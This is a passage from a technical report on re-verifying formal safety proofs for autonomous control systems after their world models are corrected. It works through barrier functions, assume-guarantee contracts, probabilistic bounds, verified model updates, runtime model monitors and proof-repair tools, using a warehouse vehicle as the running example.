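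With B = 4, the invariant is D ≥ v²/8. Braking preserves it too, but the invariant requires 12.5 m when the brakes engage, and only 12 m is left. Only the condition about the start fails, so the rest of the argument can stay if the vehicle begins braking half a metre earlier or at a lower speed.

Fulton and Platzer leave the braking rate B as a symbol in their proof, so the proof holds for any positive value of B. Engineers who do this can substitute the corrected rate and check only the starting values. Fulton and Platzer's software can also make some larger changes to a model and its proof together.

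Some proofs about probabilities are just as easy to re-check. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) study proofs that a system will reach a target with probability 1 in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*. Such a proof assigns every state a nonnegative number that, outside the target, falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step. The number can't keep falling forever, so the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1.

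Suppose a backup controller has to bring the vehicle to a parking bay, and each state is numbered by how many aisles the vehicle still has to cross. If each attempt to cross an aisle succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the vehicle where it was, the number falls by an average of 0.9 per attempt. If the correct success rate is 60%, the number still falls by an average of 0.6, so the old proof works, but the vehicle takes longer. If the corrected model includes a spot where the vehicle can get stuck for good, no numbering will work, because the vehicle cannot reach the bay from there.

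### Allowing for an error of limited size

Sometimes engineers know roughly how far off the model can be, but not exactly how it is wrong. Several recent papers on control systems turn a limit on the error into a safety margin.

Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, restate one such result before extending it. Let φ be a barrier function that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. According to the model, the controller never lets φ fall faster than αφ, so the system slows down as it nears the edge. Suppose the system's real rate of motion differs from the model's by at most γ, and moving one unit changes φ by at most L. Then

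rate of change of φ ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero at φ = −Lγ/α, so if φ starts above that value, it never falls below it. The system may leave the safe region, but by no more than Lγ/α.

For example, the simulated water tank in Mitsch and Platzer's work on monitors holds 1 litre, and φ is the empty space left in it. The controller acts every 2 seconds and never fills the tank faster than half the empty space per second, so α = 0.5. The flow missing from the model was 0.05 litres per second, so γ = 0.05, and L = 1 because each litre of water takes up a litre of space. The tank can overfill by at most 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 litres. A direct calculation gives the same limit, since 2 seconds of extra flow at 0.05 litres per second adds 0.1 litres.

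To prevent the overflow, the engineers could have the controller treat the tank as full at 0.9 litres. Mootz and colleagues warn that the engineers would then have to verify the barrier condition again at the new boundary. This is easy for the tank, because near the top the controller only has to drain 0.05 litres per second to cancel the extra flow, and it can drain up to 1. A vehicle that already brakes as hard as it can may have no such reserve, in which case moving the boundary won't help.

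The formula requires a trustworthy limit γ. After a failure, a limit based on the same tests as the original model deserves little confidence.

### Keeping the proofs of other components

If engineers have described each component by an assume-guarantee contract, correcting one component need not invalidate the proofs about the others. *Computing GR(1) Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (2026) defines such a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the component's assumptions about its inputs and G is its guarantees about its outputs. A component meets the contract if G holds whenever A does. The component's environment is valid if it satisfies A.

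The warehouse's traffic scheduler relies on the vehicle being able to stop within 14 m. If the vehicle's contract guarantees this, the scheduler's engineers don't need to know anything about brakes.

| Weakest braking | Change to the vehicle | Distance needed to stop | Scheduler's proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 m/s² | None | 13.1 m | Stands |
| 4 m/s² | Speed cap of 9.8 m/s | Just under 14 m | Stands |
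| 4 m/s² | Gap of 14.5 m | 14.5 m | Fails until the scheduler also uses 14.5 m |

The speed cap and the longer gap work equally well for the vehicle's own collision proof, but the speed cap is better for the whole warehouse because it keeps the contract. An engineer who looked only at the vehicle could easily choose the longer gap and leave people crossing in front of vehicles that can't stop in time.

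Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, prove a general rule of this kind, with funding from ARIA. In their framework, a component has an internal state, receives an input at each step and produces an output. To verify it, engineers prove two things:

- If the state is safe and the input meets the assumption, the next state is safe.
- If the state is safe, the output meets the guarantee.

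Engineers also have to verify the wiring between components. They show that the components' guarantees and the assumption about the outside world together imply every component's assumption, and that the components' guarantees imply the whole system's guarantee. Capucci and Myers prove that verified components joined by verified wiring form a verified system.

The paper doesn't discuss repairs after a failure, but its rule clearly applies to them, because the wiring check uses only the components' assumptions and guarantees, not what happens inside them. If engineers correct the vehicle and verify it again with the same contract, the rule covers the whole warehouse again, even if the vehicle now needs a completely different invariant. Nobody has to redo the scheduler's proof.

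The rule also lets two components rely on each other without the circular reasoning of the lift and door certificates, which each cited the other. It avoids this by reasoning forward in time. As long as the system starts in a safe state, each component's guarantee follows from its present state, and those guarantees support the assumptions needed for the next step.

Another of their rules generalises containment. If engineers can match every state of a new model with a state of a verified model, so that matched states stay matched as the two models run, then the new model is verified too, and a new state counts as safe if its match does. This helps when a correction only adds detail. For example, if the new model also tracks the colour of each crate, and colour never affects how anything moves, the old proof also covers the new model.

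The match has to be exact, however, so this rule doesn't apply if the braking figure is even slightly wrong. The results also concern properties that can be expressed as a set of safe states, such as never colliding. To prove that a system settles back to a steady state after a disturbance, Capucci and Myers must also check that each component has enough slack for the combination to remain stable. They present an abstract algebra and leave practical tools to future work.

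*Pacti* (2023) represents contracts in a form that software can calculate with. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin (2021), in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, checked a general theory of contracts in the proof assistant Coq, because they knew of no contract framework that had been formally proved correct. Engineers who use contracts to reuse old proofs also rely on the underlying theory, so checking it by machine removes one possible source of error.

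Contracts offer much less protection when the world breaks an assumption. If the vehicle's contract assumes a dry floor, the vehicle could take 20 m to stop on an oily floor and still meet its contract. The scheduler's proof would then no longer apply, even though every component had met its contract. After correcting a world model, engineers therefore have to compare it with the assumptions in every contract. Assumptions about things many components share, such as the floor or the power supply, need the most attention.

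### When the correction changes probabilities

Some corrections only change a world model's probabilities slightly. The engineers then need to know how much worse the old safety bound can get.

The usual measure of the change is total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose the old and corrected models differ by at most d in this sense at every step, whatever the state and action. Then the chance of a violation over n steps rises by at most nd. The argument goes as follows:

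1. Run the two models side by side from the same state, with the same policy choosing the actions.
2. At each step, pair up their outcomes so that they agree as often as possible. They then agree with probability at least 1 − d.
3. While the two runs agree, the policy has seen the same history in both and chooses the same action.
4. Over n steps, the chance that the runs ever disagree is at most 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ, which is no more than nd.
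5. If the runs never disagree, the corrected model breaks the specification only when the old one does. The extra risk is therefore at most nd.

If the old proof gave a bound of 0.0001 over 1,000 steps and d is 0.000001 per step, the new bound is 0.0001 + 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.0011, which is eleven times the old one.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same pairing argument for AI systems that learn by trial and error. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove the bound of 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ for a broad class of probabilistic models, which has the same form as the earlier bound for a model that may be wrong at each step. They also show that the bound is tight, so improving it requires knowing more about the models. The definition of closeness matters, because under a looser one that Bian and Abate discuss from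 other papers, two models can count as almost identical and still give completely different chances of reaching some state within two steps.

If the permitted risk is 0.001, the new bound of 0.0011 is slightly too high. The issuer could shorten the authorised period to 900 steps, which lowers the bound to 0.001. The engineers could also count only the steps that the correction affects. If the correction concerns braking, and the vehicle brakes on at most 50 of the 1,000 steps, the extra risk is at most 50 × 0.000001, and the bound is 0.00015.

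This method suits rare events, however severe, but is useless for small errors that happen every time. If the brakes always decelerate the vehicle at 4.9 m/s², and the model has them always giving exactly 5 m/s², the two distributions have no outcome in common, so d is 1 and the bound is uninformative. Yet the vehicle needs only 20 cm more to stop, which the margin easily covers. For errors like this, engineers should compare the extra stopping distance with the margin instead of using the probability bound.

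The bound is also pessimistic, because it counts every run in which the models disagree as a violation. Akshay and colleagues found something similar when they worked out how accurate a model must be for a proof about reaching a target to carry over to the true system. Proofs that met their condition always carried over, but in experiments the proof often remained valid even when the condition failed. So if the general bound is too weak, the engineers should check the old proof directly against the corrected probabilities before they abandon it.

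The engineers can calculate d because both models are written down. They can't calculate how far the corrected model is from the real world, and they may not be able to estimate it from data. Bian and Abate show that if two models differ by at most 0.001 over a whole run, an observer who watches one run and guesses which model produced it will be right at most 50.05% of the time. Akshay and colleagues prove that no number of samples fixed in advance is enough if important events can be arbitrarily rare. By their formula, it takes about 3 million samples to have a 95% chance of observing an event with a probability of one in a million. Akshay and colleagues can give a guarantee only if someone already knows a lower limit on the probability of every possible event, which a warehouse operator is unlikely to know.

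### Corrections that need a new proof

Some corrections change what the world model is about, and then there may be nothing for the old proof to cover.

The corrected model may need different variables, for example if the engineers had treated the vehicle as a point and now have to include its length and steering. The old barrier function isn't defined for the new states. Bousias, Stamouli and colleagues (2026) show in *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* how to still use it in some cases. They match each state of the detailed model with the closest state of the simple one, evaluate the old barrier function there, and subtract a margin that grows with the distance between the two states. In their example, they prove safety for a simple model that treats a quadrotor drone as a point that can accelerate in any direction, then use the result to keep a full model of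 the drone away from obstacles.

To do this, engineers need a measure of the distance between the two models' states. The measure has to limit the difference between the models' outputs, such as position, and a suitable controller has to make it shrink over time. They also need a limit on the remaining mismatch in how the models move. Proving all this takes substantial new work, but it saves them from designing a new barrier function.

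A new kind of actor is harder to accommodate. If the old model contained only stationary obstacles and forklifts now use the same aisles, the invariant has no term for a forklift's speed. Spare stopping distance doesn't help, because a forklift can hit a vehicle that has already stopped. The nd bound still works if forklifts are extremely rare, since it counts every run with a forklift as a collision, but it is useless if one appears every hour. Some actors don't have a fixed probability of appearing, such as people who learn that the vehicle always stops and begin stepping out in front of it.

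Keeping several candidate models doesn't avoid this problem. Fulton and Platzer prove that a system choosing among models at runtime stays safe, but they assume that one of the candidates is accurate. If none of them includes a forklift, the theorem doesn't apply.

A missing variable can be worse, because the model may show no error. Mootz and colleagues construct a system with two variables, x₁ and x₂, and a model that tracks only x₁. The system is unsafe when 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ is negative, where ℓ is a positive constant. They compare two runs in which x₁ stays at 0. In one, x₂ also stays at 0 and the system is safe forever. In the other, x₂ starts slightly above 0 and grows exponentially, so the safety quantity eventually becomes negative and keeps falling without limit.

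The model predicts x₁ perfectly in both runs, so its measured error is zero, and so is the margin for model error, Lγ/α. A monitor that records only x₁ and the controller's commands can't distinguish the runs, because its readings are identical in both. In the warehouse, for example, a vehicle could move exactly as the model predicts while a damaged battery overheats.

Some missing variables are less dangerous. If x₂ tends to settle down, or can do only limited harm, engineers can allow for the worst case with a larger margin. If x₂ affects x₁, they may be able to estimate x₂. Mootz and colleagues therefore add a second margin to the one for model error. It equals how much safety can vary among states that the model represents as the same. In tests on learned models of a cart balancing a pole, the second margin indicated which models gave a useful safety bound, but the size of the model error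 did not.

Engineers should therefore be wary of a corrected model even if it fits all the recordings. If the recordings contain only position and speed, a good fit is no evidence about the battery. To rule out a fire, the engineers would have to measure the battery's temperature, add it to the model and prove safety again.

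## Changing a world model and its proof together

When the old proof no longer covers the corrected world model, engineers can write a new one from scratch. For some common corrections, software can instead change the model, the controller and the proof in one operation, which Fulton and Platzer call a "verification-preserving model update". They first defined it in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) and developed it fully in 2019. An update takes a formula and its proof script and produces a changed formula with its own proof script. This work concerns verified control systems, some with a learned controller, and the experiments are simulations.

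### The formula and its proof script

The formula uses differential dynamic logic, a logic for programs that control physical machines. It has the form

init → [(ctrl; plant)\*] safe.

Here, init describes the starting conditions, ctrl is the control program, and plant is a set of differential equations for the physical world. As in the ModelPlex derivation, the star and square brackets mean that safe must hold after every run, however many times ctrl and plant repeat. A run can end at any moment, so the formula also covers the time between control decisions.

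In the warehouse, plant would model the vehicle's position as changing at the rate v and its speed as changing at the rate a, and ctrl would choose a. The controller may always brake. It may do something else only if the vehicle could carry on for one more control cycle and still stop in time.

Fulton and Platzer's proof script for a similar car has three commands. The first takes the starting conditions as given. The second supplies the braking invariant, distance left > v²/(2B). The third makes the theorem prover, KeYmaera X, finish the remaining cases automatically.

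The method works because the equations in plant are assumptions about the world, while the limits in ctrl follow from those equations and the safety property. When data show that the equations are wrong, software can correct them and then derive new limits and a new proof.

KeYmaera X checks the new script, so a bug in the update software should make the proof fail rather than produce a false one. But it can't check whether the new formula describes the warehouse. Fulton and Platzer intend an update to preserve the original safety property, but their formal definition requires only that the new script prove the new formula. A program that replaced every formula with "1 = 1" would satisfy that definition. Reviewers therefore have to check that the safety condition is still the one they approved and that the vehicle can meet the starting conditions.

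### Five kinds of update

| Update | Change to the model | Change to the controller | Change to the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a parameter | A measured number replaces a symbol such as B | The same number goes into its limits | The same number goes into the invariant |
| Replace a worst-case bound | A closer approximation replaces the bound | Its limits can be less cautious | Each case gains a step showing that the approximation is still a bound |
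| Add a disturbance | The equations gain an error term | Its limits allow for the error | The proof allows for the error too |
| Make a static obstacle move | The obstacle gets equations of motion | It keeps away from the obstacle's whole path | Each case gains facts about that path |
| Learn linear dynamics | Software finds equations that fit the data | Software derives a safe controller from them | Software writes a complete proof |

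Adding a disturbance is the closest match for weak brakes. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer model a car whose real acceleration is a + d, where d can take any value between two known limits. If d is at most d_max, the car always brakes at B − d_max or more, and the invariant becomes

distance left > v²/(2(B − d_max)).

With B = 5 and d_max = 1, this is v²/8, the invariant that the engineers found by hand for braking of 4 m/s².

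However, the derived controller is more cautious than the hand correction. If the vehicle's 0.2 s delay is modelled as one control cycle with no requested acceleration, the disturbance still applies during that cycle, so the vehicle could speed up from 10 to 10.2 m/s before it brakes. It would travel 2.02 m during the delay and 10.2²/8 = 13.0 m while braking, about 15 m in total, compared with 14.5 m under the hand correction. Engineers could recover the half metre by applying the disturbance only while the vehicle brakes, but they would have to make that change themselves.

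The worst-case update replaces a crude bound with a few terms of a series. Suppose drag reduces a coasting vehicle's speed to e^(−t) of its original value after t seconds. A crude model might assume that the vehicle doesn't slow down at all. The first three terms of the series for e^(−t), 1 − t + t²/2, give a tighter bound that is never below the true value. At 0.2 s the bound is 0.82 and the true value is 0.819. This update makes the system more efficient by giving up some of its safety margin, so it is a poor choice just after a failure.

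The paper's example of a moving obstacle is a point that travels in a circle. The controller has to stay clear of the entire circle, even when the obstacle is on the far side. The printed equations, x′ = −y and y′ = −x, describe a hyperbola. A circle needs x′ = −y and y′ = x, so this is probably a misprint. Entering the printed equations into a prover would expose the error, because they don't keep x² + y² constant. The prover would not detect a real obstacle, such as a forklift, leaving the circle that the model assumes.

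The software can learn linear dynamics without an earlier model, given recordings of past runs and a safety constraint. According to Fulton and Platzer, it searches exhaustively through possible equations, solves those that fit and uses the solutions to compute a safe controller. The proof then splits the control program into cases and solves the equations in each. This works only for linear equations whose solutions the prover can handle automatically.

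The software can correct only the types of error that someone has anticipated. None of these updates would turn a model of stationary obstacles into one where people step out in front of vehicles on purpose. Fulton and Platzer say updates can run while a system operates but are easiest at design time, because computing a new proof takes a lot of work. After a failure, the vehicles are stopped or limited to a backup mode, so engineers can run the updates offline and review the results.

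### Keeping several models and dropping the wrong ones

Updates can also produce a set of verified models before anyone knows which is right. *Safe AI for CPS* suggests applying every update to every model for a fixed number of rounds. In three rounds, the four updates that start from an existing model could produce up to 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 new models from one, although some would be duplicates.

Fulton and Platzer's companion algorithm, model update learning, chooses among such models while the system runs. It works with any reinforcement learning method, in which an AI system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Each model in the set M comes with two ModelPlex monitors: a model monitor that checks the physics and a controller monitor that checks proposed actions. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

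1. Record the starting state as both the previous and the current state, and note that the system has not acted yet.
2. Repeat the remaining steps until the task is finished.
3. If the system has acted, give each model monitor the previous state, the action and the current state. Keep only the models whose monitors pass: M = {m ∈ M : m explains the last step}.
4. List the permitted actions: {a : every m ∈ M says that a is safe in the current state}.
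5. Let the learning system choose one of them.
6. Save the current state as the previous one, then carry out the action and observe the new state and the reward.
7. Let the learning system update itself from what happened.

Suppose the warehouse engineers have three verified models, in which the brakes slow the vehicle at exactly 5, 4 and 3 m/s². From 10 m/s, the vehicle would need 12, 14.5 or 18.7 m to stop, so it has to start with a gap of 18.7 m. The vehicle brakes once and slows at 4 m/s². The algorithm drops the other two models, and from then on a gap of 14.5 m is enough.

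The vehicle can shorten its gap only because each model predicts a specific braking rate. If a model allowed any rate from 3 m/s² upwards, stronger braking would never contradict it, and the vehicle would have to keep its 18.7 m gap permanently.

A vehicle that never brakes learns nothing about its brakes, so Fulton and Platzer describe an active version of their method that favours safe actions for which the models predict different outcomes. If every state has a safe action that would show a given wrong model to be wrong, the probability that this model is never ruled out tends to zero.

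Without that condition, an experiment can eliminate one model and make it impossible to test another. In the paper's counterexample, the system can set x to 0 or 1 once, and x then grows at a rate of 0, 5 or x itself. Setting x to 0 distinguishes the rate of 5 from the other two. But x then stays at 0 whether its rate is 0 or x, so later observations can't distinguish those two models. Setting x to 1 would have distinguished all three.

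### What the safety theorem requires

Fulton and Platzer prove that the system stays safe throughout if the initial set contains an accurate model. A model is accurate if it has a valid safety proof and the real world responds as its equations allow whenever its controller permits an action. The argument goes one step at a time:

- The accurate model explains what just happened, so the algorithm keeps it.
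- The next action must be safe under every remaining model, including the accurate one.
- The accurate model's proof therefore applies, and the next state is safe.

The theorem also requires at least one permitted action in every state. This condition can fail when models disagree. If one model requires the vehicle to brake for a person ahead and another requires it to speed up because a forklift is behind it, no action is safe under both.

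The first step also assumes that the accurate model's monitor passes every real event. But monitors can raise false alarms, and a single one could make the algorithm drop the accurate model permanently. The guarantee needs monitors that flag an event exactly when it violates their model, and readings accurate enough for real events to pass the accurate model's monitor.

The accurate model also has to stay accurate. Suppose the vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry floor, so the algorithm drops the 4 m/s² model. The algorithm never restores a dropped model, even if the vehicle then drives onto oil. Fulton and Platzer handle planned changes by restoring the full set of models whenever the system moves to a new subtask, as long as the end of one subtask is a safe start for the next. They simulated this with a car that crosses an intersection and then meets a pedestrian at a crossing. Warehouse engineers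 could restore every model at the entrance to each aisle, but the vehicle would have to slow down there until it had tested its brakes again.

*Safe AI for CPS* relaxes the main condition slightly. The accurate model doesn't have to be in the original set if the designers have applied a chain of updates that produces it. They still have to foresee the kind of error, but not exactly how it will combine with other errors.

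### When no model is left

If observations contradict every model, the set M is empty. Step 4 then permits every action, because a condition on all the members of an empty set is always true. The published listing has no special case for this, so the learning system could accelerate towards an obstacle.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, since an accurate model with exact monitors would still be in the set. But the theorem's condition is the one most likely to fail in practice. *Safe AI for CPS* discusses the case where the set is empty, and suggests looking for any model that might give reasonable behaviour, using an unverified one only as a last resort.

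A deployed version should check between steps 3 and 4 whether M is empty. If it is, the deployed version should hand over to a backup controller, and the issuer should suspend the certificate, because the system has contradicted every model the certificate relied on. The deployed version should also hand over to the backup controller if step 4 finds no permitted action.

The backup's model should stay outside M. If the engineers added a model with braking as weak as 2 m/s² to M, the algorithm would rarely run out of models, but the main controller would have to drive as cautiously as the backup.

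Even an immediate handover can come too late. Suppose M contains only the 5 and 4 m/s² models, but the brakes actually give 3 m/s². The vehicle keeps a gap of 14.5 m and has 12.5 m left when the brakes engage. Its first stop contradicts both models, but the vehicle still hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 3 × 12.5) = 5 m/s. Gentle brake tests well away from obstacles would reveal the error sooner.

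### The cruise-control experiment

Fulton and Platzer tested the algorithm on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car in front. In their simulation, an unknown factor multiplied the acceleration the controller requested. They chose this factor at random for each of 1,000 training episodes and kept it constant within each episode of at most 100 steps. They used updates to add the factor to the model and derive a controller, and the algorithm then identified the factor's value during the run.

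Fulton and Platzer compared this with justified speculative control, their earlier method from *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), which uses a single model. While the model monitor passes, the system may choose only actions the model shows to be safe. When the monitor fails, the system may choose any action. A refined version then rewards the system for reducing the difference between what the model predicts and what happens, which tends to bring it back to situations the model describes.

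The new algorithm had 204 fewer crashes than the earlier method over 1,000 episodes and earned more reward. Fulton and Platzer report that it had no safety violations, so the earlier method would have crashed about once every five episodes.

The experiment was designed to include the right model among the candidates, so this result shows the benefit of having it there but not what happens when it is missing. The simulation also advanced in discrete steps, although the proofs concern continuous motion. The researchers describe this approximation as conservative. They translated the monitors into Python by hand, so an error in the translation would have been a fault in the trusted base. They point to a verified way of compiling such models but did not use it here.

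### Learning a new model after a mismatch

In *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2019) look at what an AI system should do when its model turns out to be wrong. They first tried penalising it for proposing actions that the safety check rejected, but this reduced its performance and did not steer it away from unsafe states.

One paper recommends that the system work out why its predictions failed, build a new model and derive a new, provably correct controller from it. In a simulated test, a system was told which actions it could take and had to learn their effects. It produced much better limits on its actions than those based on the designers' assumptions. The paper calls its experiments exploratory. A system that rewrites its own world model also changes what its certificate covers, so after a real failure it would be safer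 for the system to propose the new model and for people to review it before it takes effect.

### One proof with adjustable bounds

Later work from Platzer's group avoids the list of models. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) consider finite families of models too limited a way to express uncertainty. They write a single proof with symbols for bounds on the unknown quantities, and the system tightens these bounds as it collects measurements. The proof holds for any correct bounds, so tightening them requires no new proof.

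In one of their examples, a train's real acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown constants. If θ is at least θ_low, φ is at most φ_high, and B is the strongest braking the controller can command, full braking slows the train at a rate of at least θ_low × B − φ_high. The controller uses this rate to decide when the train may speed up. Tighter bounds on θ and φ can only make the controller less restrictive, so they never turn a state that was proved safe into an unsafe one.

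Measurements are noisy, so the guarantee is probabilistic. The designers set a total tolerated chance of failure, such as one in a million, and each estimate uses up part of it. For the average of n independent measurements with normally distributed noise, the system has to allow for an error of

σz/√n,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on the chance of failure. For one in a million, z is about 4.75.

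Suppose the warehouse vehicle's braking measurements average 5 m/s², with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², and the engineers use the whole allowance for one estimate. After a single measurement, they can count on braking of only 5 − 2.4 = 2.6 m/s² and must allow 21 m for the vehicle to stop. After 100 measurements, they can count on 4.76 m/s² and must allow 12.5 m.

The system must not pick its measurements after seeing their values, or it could keep only those that favour faster driving. Feng and colleagues also forbid it from using the same measurement in more than one control cycle, because earlier measurements may have influenced where it went next.

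Their design requires engineers to prove that at least one action is always available while the invariant and the bounds hold. A fallback policy replaces any action that the monitor rejects. The train's fallback is to brake as hard as it can.

Feng and colleagues' guarantee still requires the true model to be in the family they wrote down. If the brakes wear out after the bounds have tightened, the old measurements will support a bound that is no longer true. The framework can represent some changes, such as a track whose slope varies with position. This requires a limit on how quickly the slope can vary, and the framework loosens a local bound as the train moves away from where it took the measurement. Oil is harder to represent this way, because a vehicle can go from full grip to very little within a few centimetres.

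### Proving that an edit preserves safety

Prebet and Platzer (2026), in *Refactoring-as-Propositions*, turn the edit itself into something that a prover can check. They write α ≤ β when every state that program α can reach from a given start is one that β can also reach from there. One rule of their logic is then

α ≤ β → ([β]φ → [α]φ).

If φ holds after every run of β, it also holds after every run of α. Engineers can use this form of the containment rule inside a proof. It also applies to parts of a program, so replacing one part with a more restricted version preserves the safety of the whole.

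Suppose the engineers have proved the corrected warehouse model safe when the controller may keep driving only if the gap is at least 14.5 m. The operator later raises the minimum to 20 m. Any gap of at least 20 m is also at least 14.5 m, so the prover can reuse the old safety proof without repeating the braking argument.

Some edits are safe only in context, for example because an earlier test has already ruled out a case. The prover must then show that the condition making the edit safe holds at that point in the program, but the rest of the proof can stay the same.

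Adding a variable that nothing else uses can also change a model's behavior unexpectedly. Prebet and Platzer describe a step that checks whether the new variable x is 0 and then sets it to 1. This is harmless if x starts at 0 and the step runs once. Inside a loop, the check fails on the second pass and the run ends there, so a safety proof of the edited model would cover only the first pass. Their method includes rules for adding such variables soundly.

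Like containment in general, the rule rarely helps engineers correct the failed world model. They can use it to carry over later restrictions on the controller, but they first need a proof that covers the weaker brakes.

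## Repairing proofs that no longer check

Software can update a world model and its proof together only for kinds of correction that someone has prepared for. For any other correction, engineers change the world model, rerun the checker and get a list of errors. They can then write a new proof or repair the old one by keeping every lemma that still checks and finding and adapting the steps that fail.

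### What breaks

Suppose the proof that the warehouse vehicle stops in time has three lemmas:

1. The vehicle travels at most 2 m before the brakes engage.
2. It travels at most 10 m while braking.
3. It therefore needs at most 12 m, so a 14 m gap is enough.

The engineers then correct the weakest braking from 5 m/s² to 4.5 m/s². Lemma 1 still checks because it doesn't involve braking strength. Lemma 2 fails because the vehicle can now take 11.1 m to brake, and lemma 3 fails because it relies on lemma 2. The engineers change 10 to 11.2 and 12 to 13.2, and the proof checks again. The theorem that a 14 m gap is enough stays the same.

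If the corrected figure is 4 m/s², the total is 14.5 m. No change to the proof's steps can help, because the theorem is false. But the checker may report the same kind of error as before, since it usually can't distinguish a false theorem from a true one with a broken proof. Anyone who only wants the error to go away could change 14 to 15 in the theorem, or add an assumption that the floor is dry.

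A large proof may have thousands of lemmas, and one failure can hide others. Engineers can tell the checker to accept a failed lemma temporarily and continue, to see which later steps fail independently. The proof assistants Lean and Isabelle both use the command "sorry" for this. Nobody should issue a certificate while any of these commands remain in the proof.

### How easily harmless edits break proofs

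A proof can also break when the system's behaviour hasn't changed. Engineers usually write a proof as a script of commands, such as "expand this definition" or "simplify", and these commands often depend on exactly how the program is written.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested whether proofs still check after refactoring. They rewrote 185 small Lean programs from a public benchmark in five ways that preserve behaviour, and kept the 458 versions that Lean could prove equivalent to the originals. They then reran the old proofs without changing them or the specifications. Some of the proofs came with the benchmark, and three AI models specialised in theorem proving wrote the others.

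| Change to the program | Supplied proofs that still checked | AI proofs that still checked (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| Give the result a temporary name | 100% | 100% |
| Move the whole program into a helper function | 2% | 10–25% |
| Move one branch into a helper function | 18% | 20–25% |
| Swap two operands, such as a + b to b + a | 18% | 55–61% |
| Reverse a condition and swap its branches | 67% | 88–100% |

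When Mandiga and Li compared only programs that had both kinds of proof, the AI proofs also did better, by 16 to 20 percentage points. But each model had only 21 to 25 such programs, all short. Even with five attempts, each model had proved only 14–16% of the benchmark's programs correct.

Most of the supplied proofs begin by expanding the program's definition. If someone has moved the program into a helper function, this reveals only the helper's name, and the next command has nothing to work on. Adding that name to a single command repaired 109 of the 139 failures on which Mandiga and Li tried it, and the repair typically changed two words or symbols on one line. The number of broken proofs is therefore a poor guide to the amount of repair work.

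No style of proof still checked after every change. Some proofs include a step stating that the function equals its original text by definition. These proofs still checked after the move to a helper function in all six programs where they occurred, but failed in all three where the edit changed the logic of the text.

### Repair across equivalent types

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2021) describes Pumpkin Pi, a tool that repairs Coq proofs after someone reorganises a data type. The simplest example is a list, which is defined as either empty or an element placed in front of another list, in that order. Swapping the two cases changes nothing about lists, but it breaks proof scripts that handle the empty case first. The six lines of one script from Coq's standard library can be ordered in 720 ways, but reordering them isn't enough to repair the script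 because some commands also need different arguments.

Pumpkin Pi avoids this by working on the proof term, the detailed low-level proof that Coq builds from a script and then checks. The repair goes as follows:

1. Establish that the two types are equivalent. This requires a function from the old type to the new one and another function back, such that going there and back always returns the original value. For the list, the tool finds and proves this automatically.
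2. Describe both types in a common form, which Ringer and colleagues call a configuration. It sets out how to build a value of each type and how to reason about one by cases or induction, with the cases in the same order for both.
3. Rewrite the old proof term in this common form, replace the old type's parts with the new type's, and simplify.
4. Have Coq check the new term, so that a bug in the tool can't make a false proof pass.
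5. Turn the term back into a suggested script that people can read and maintain.

The configuration must also cover facts that Coq can prove by computation for one type but not the other. When Ringer and colleagues changed numbers from unary to binary, some steps that had needed no proof then required a lemma.

The repaired proof doesn't refer to the old type, so engineers can delete that type. A simpler method would convert values back to the old type wherever the proof needed it, but engineers would then have to keep both types.

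An engineer at the company Galois used the tool while verifying an implementation of the TLS handshake, which sets up secure internet connections. For lists that record their own length, it helped the researchers finish in hours some proofs they had struggled with for days. It saved no time on some other changes, including the move to binary numbers. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (Viola, Fan and Ringer, 2023) extends the method to types in which different representations count as the same value, as 1/2 and 2/4 do for fractions.

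The method suits changes in how engineers describe the world. If they switch the warehouse model from metres to centimetres, each old state matches exactly one new state, and the repaired theorem has the same meaning as the original.

The tool doesn't suit a change in the facts, because it preserves the old theorem's meaning, and after a model error that meaning has to change. For example, the engineers could match every braking rate of at least 4 m/s² with a rate of at least 5 m/s² by adding 1, which is a valid equivalence. But carrying the stopping theorem across it would produce a true theorem about a vehicle that brakes 1 m/s² harder than its listed rate, and that theorem would be useless for the vehicle in the warehouse. Ringer and colleagues point out that infinitely many equivalences can correspond to a change, and that only some of them are useful.

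Adding a new case is somewhere in between. When Ringer and colleagues added a new kind of expression to a small programming language, they matched the new type with the old type plus a separate type for the additions. The proofs for the old cases carried over, but the new cases still needed work, and the approach did not save time over manual repair. If warehouse engineers added forklifts to a list of obstacle types in this way, they might keep the proofs for shelves and crates but would have to prove the forklift case from scratch.

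### What maintenance costs

The best-known figures for a large verified system come from the seL4 kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the group that developed it, reports that the original project took about 25 person-years, including design and programming, and that the proof was 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C. The team later added reply capabilities, a feature for answering messages between programs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that verifying the kernel again took about a person-year. Reverification for this one feature therefore took about 4% of the effort of the original project.

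That may understate the cost of correcting a mistake. A developer on the seL4 mailing list wrote that changing something central could invalidate a lot of the proof, but that this had not happened often because the team tried to choose changes that suited the existing design. Engineers who discover a false premise have to correct it whether or not the change suits the design.

The proof has since grown to well over a million lines. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) describes an effort to prove that seL4 prevents programs from leaking secrets through the timing of their operations. The researchers developed their model separately from the existing proofs because changing the central definitions would have affected so much else.

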